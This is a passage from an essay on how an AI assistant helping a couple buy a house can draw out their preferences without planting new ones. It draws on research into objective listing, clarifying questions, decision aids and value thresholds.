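| 5. Checks | Suggests trying the commute, waiting, asking an outsider and rereading the first list | Little or none |

### The client's own list comes first

Simply asking the couple to look over their list and add anything they missed hardly works. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, had 295 MBA students list what mattered to them in choosing an internship. The students listed 6.4 objectives on average, and then each got one of six prompts to add more. Five of the prompts began with a warning that people usually list less than half of their important objectives at first, and that most can think of more without much effort.

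| Prompt | Students who added anything | Average number added |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 20% | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any more | 88% | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 87% | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 94% | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 87% | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any more under four categories | 81% | 3.56 |

The warning made the biggest difference, and students given higher targets added more objectives. They rated the added objectives about as important as their original ones (7.2 against 7.3 on a nine-point scale), so they don't seem to have been padding their lists. They may still have made up some objectives on the spot because the researchers insisted that something was missing. But the students supplied the content themselves, so the prompt was much less likely to create a particular want than a remark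 about walkable streets would be.

Categories helped less clearly. Adding them to the warning raised the average from 2.77 to 3.56, a difference that could easily be chance. In another experiment, with 158 MBA students, those given categories from the start listed an average of 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for those given a blank page. But when both groups later ticked the relevant objectives on a master list, each group had left an average of 7.9 of them off their own lists. Categories are probably still worth including after the client has made her own list. When Bond and colleagues asked students why their lists for choosing a poster were incomplete, about half of those who answered said they had thought too narrowly.

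Showing students examples seemed to make their lists worse. Some of the 158 students saw four sample objectives at the top of the page, and they missed an average of 10.8 objectives. All four samples concerned a school's quality or reputation, so a more varied set might have narrowed their thinking less. But "a walkable street" is also a sample objective, and the couple may give a poorer list if the assistant suggests it before they have listed their own.

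The couple's first list had three requirements, and Bond and colleagues suggest aiming to double a first list, so the assistant could give the warning and ask for at least three more. It could offer headings such as the house, the area, an ordinary weekday, money after the purchase and life in five years. It should ask each partner separately, because Bond and colleagues warn that discussion can shift people's attention from their own ideas to the ones they hear. It should then save both lists in the couple's own words.

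Developers can train a language model to ask broad questions before narrow ones. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) started with written profiles of people's tastes in films. They removed one piece of information at a time, from the most specific to the most general, and had a large model write a question that would recover each piece. They then trained a smaller model to ask those questions in the opposite order. It learned to ask about genres and decades first, then directors, and finally details such as special effects.

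In tests with simulated users, the trained model could ask up to ten questions to rebuild each profile. Training raised its score for overlap with the wording of the true profile from 0.40 to 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. But, as in COSHOP, no question could change what the simulated users wanted. When a profile contained nothing on a subject, the simulated user expressed no preference, whereas a real client might make one up to be helpful.

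### Offering the guess

If neither partner has mentioned walking by now, the assistant can raise it. It might say, "You told me you like your evenings out, so you might want restaurants within walking distance, but I'm guessing from one remark. With a toddler, you might equally prefer a quiet street and a bigger garden. Does either matter to you, and what would you give up for it?"

Naming the remark lets the couple correct the assistant's interpretation of it, perhaps by explaining that they spend their evenings at friends' houses. It could also make the guess more persuasive, since people seem to take a label more seriously when they think their own behaviour prompted it. Offering the opposite guess too should offset some of this by showing that the assistant knows too little to choose between them. It may also help if the assistant says how uncertain it is. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng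 and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people relied less on a language model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. The last question asks for a sacrifice because a bare "yes" is weak evidence that the need is real.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025) ran the closest test of this step in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. They asked 21 people to judge whether a character in a simple apple-picking game was behaving respectfully, and nine others to decide what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. Each person commented on a few examples. A language model then guessed which features the person was relying on, suggested others, and asked why each did or didn't matter.

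After the dialogue, everyone judged 50 new cases. A model given the whole dialogue predicted these judgements better than one given only comments on examples (68% to 59% in the game, and 65% to 53% in the dilemmas). This suggests that offering a guess alongside alternatives helps people explain what they value.

But the dialogue may have produced some of the improvement by changing what people valued. In interviews, several participants said the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider what they meant by respect, and seven of the 21 revised their earlier answers during the dialogue. Participants judged the 50 cases after the dialogue, so a model with access to the system's suggestions would predict their judgments better even if the suggestions had given them the idea. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by also having people judge some cases before the dialogue.

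### How much would walkability have to matter?

Suppose the couple say that walkability matters a bit, but they can't say how much. They are choosing between two houses, which the assistant has scored from 0 to 1:

| | Fit with the couple's own list | Walkability |
|---|---|---|
| House A, three bedrooms on a cul-de-sac | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| House B, two bedrooms near the shops | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Let *w* be the share of the decision that depends on walkability, with the rest depending on their own list. The total scores are

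*A = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.2w = 0.8 − 0.6w*

*B = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w*

House B wins if 0.6 + 0.3*w* is greater than 0.8 − 0.6*w*, which means that

*w > 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 22%*

House A wins by 0.74 to 0.63 if walkability gets 10% of the weight, but house B wins by 0.72 to 0.56 if it gets 40%. The assistant can tell the couple that house A fits their list better, and that house B becomes the better choice if walkability counts for more than about a fifth of the decision. It doesn't need to guess how much weight they give walkability.

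Few people can judge whether something should count for a fifth of a decision, so the assistant should restate the threshold as a trade. If the missing bedroom accounts for the whole difference in how well the houses fit the list, the couple only have to decide whether they would give up the third bedroom to live near the shops. They may find that much easier, and they don't have to settle on an exact weight.

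The threshold still depends on the assistant's scores and on which needs it includes:

| Change to the example | House B wins if walkability carries more than |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| House B scores 0.7 on walkability | 29% |
| House A scores 0.7 on the couple's list | 13% |
| The garden, which wasn't on the list, carries 20% of the weight, and A scores 0.9 on it to B's 0.3 | 31% |

The last row shows why the assistant should also mention the opposite need. If it raised walkability but not the smaller gardens near the shops, it would favour house B even though its arithmetic was correct.

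Nobody seems to have tested thresholds like this one on home buyers. The nearest evidence comes from exercises that help patients work out what matters to them. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed trials of 43 such exercises. Eleven of the trials measured the share of people whose choices conflicted with their stated values, and the exercises reduced it by four percentage points. In the most successful type, patients rated how much each feature mattered to them, and the exercise then calculated how well each treatment fitted their ratings.

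That success is partly due to the design of the exercises, because telling people which option fits their ratings will lead more of them to pick it. Witteman and colleagues also caution that these exercises may use a fixed list of features that people can't add to, which is another reason to begin with the client's list. Many of the trials used imaginary decisions.

Fuller decision aids, such as pamphlets, videos and websites, also explain the options and their likely benefits and harms. The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), combined 209 trials with 107,698 participants. People who used an aid were 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, and scored 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge. They regretted their decisions about as much as other participants did.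 The result on values came from 21 of the 209 trials. Confidence in it is only moderate because so few trials provided data, according to Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*.

Decision aids don't always add much to a good conversation. In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, patients who had counselling alone fell from about 57 to 10 on a 100-point scale of conflict about their decision, and those who also used an aid fell from 43 to 9. After adjustment, the aid made no difference to patients, though caregivers benefited slightly. The study had only 74 patients, so it could have missed a modest effect on some of them, but counselling had also left little conflict for an aid to reduce.

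Asking the couple whether they feel clear about what they want is a poor way to judge any of this. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024), 282 people who had experienced other cancers imagined choosing a treatment for lung cancer. Some of them first compared 12 pairs of treatments, and a program worked out from their answers what mattered most to them. They felt no clearer about their values than people who weren't given this exercise, but their choices matched those values more often. The result on matching is tentative, because the researchers devised the measure after collecting the data and worked out people's values differently in the two groups.

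### Checks before an offer

Good questions can make clients less careful afterwards. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as finding a flat in Chicago. Half answered two questions from an AI assistant before getting its recommendation, and the other half got a recommendation straight away. Two of every three recommendations broke one of the stated requirements.

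People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reading each recommendation (55 seconds, compared with 81 in the other group) and accepted more of the flawed ones unchanged (52%, compared with 39%). Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because their recommendations followed the preferences they had just given. The difference in how often people noticed the errors could also be due to chance.

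The clearer warning is that the group that answered questions accepted 60% of the flawed recommendations when the error concerned a subject the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else. If the assistant asks the couple whether they would rather live near restaurants or a park, then recommends a house that is beside a park but 55 minutes from work, they may overlook the commute because they feel they have already dealt with location. The assistant should therefore check its recommendation against every original requirement, and ask the couple to do the same.

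Four further checks suit a purchase that is hard to undo, although there is little or no direct evidence that they improve home buying:

- **Try the commute.** Whoever will do the drive should do it at eight on a weekday, with the nursery stop, and come back at rush hour. This costs a morning and an evening, far less than renting first, though it won't show what the drive is like after a year.
- **Wait before making an offer.** Even one night gives the couple time away from the assistant's praise. They could each write down why they want the house without rereading the conversation. In a fast market they may lose a house by waiting, so they should agree on the length of the pause before they find one they love.
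- **Ask someone with no stake.** A friend who earns nothing from the sale could read the couple's original lists and the details of both houses before seeing the assistant's recommendation. A second chatbot is a weaker check, because it may run on the same model.
- **Return to the first list.** The assistant can mark each reason for buying as something the couple listed at the start, something they added after the broad prompt, or something it suggested. The couple should do this before the offer, and again a year after moving in.

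If house B wins only because of reasons the assistant suggested, the couple have good reason to visit the street again before they bid. They may still be right to buy it, since people learn things during a search. The comparison a year later could also help the company improve its assistant, provided the company allows for people growing fond of houses they can't easily leave.

### Tiring questions, tilted questions and clients who want an answer

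A few questions probably wouldn't exhaust the client. People who answered questions in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues rated them about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. But they had just two questions per decision, each with two possible answers. Decision aids added a minute and a half to a medical consultation when doctors used them during the visit. The dialogues that Blair and colleagues tested took 16 to 18 minutes on average, which seems short for someone spending $450,000, though it might annoy someone choosing a film.

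The assistant can also skip questions whose answers wouldn't change the comparison. If house B fitted the couple's list better than house A and was also more walkable, B would rank higher however much the couple cared about walkability, so the assistant wouldn't need to ask about it to compare the two.

A more serious objection is that no way of asking is neutral, which is true even of this procedure. Witteman and colleagues report that different exercises produced different patterns in what patients considered important, and the suggestions in the reflective dialogue changed what some people meant by respect. But this influence affects the choice only if it moves the client across the threshold. If the couple's weight on walkability is 35% under one set of questions and 50% under another, house B is the better choice either way. If the weights are 15% and 30%, their choice depends on which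 questions they were asked, and the assistant should say so. A company could also measure this influence by randomizing the order of the questions and comparing clients' resulting preferences.

Finally, some clients want to be told what to buy. Decision aids reduced by 28% the share of patients who left the decision to their doctor, but some still did. Stacey and colleagues don't report in their summary how many of those patients preferred this. If a tired couple asks an assistant which house to buy, refusing to recommend one would be unhelpful, and the assistant can recommend one without choosing their values for them. It could say, "I'd buy house A because it fits what you told me. I'd change my mind if you would give up the third bedroom to live near the shops."

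This gives no weight to walkability until the couple confirm they want it. They may lose out if they simply forgot to mention it, but they know what would change the recommendation and can ask for house B instead.
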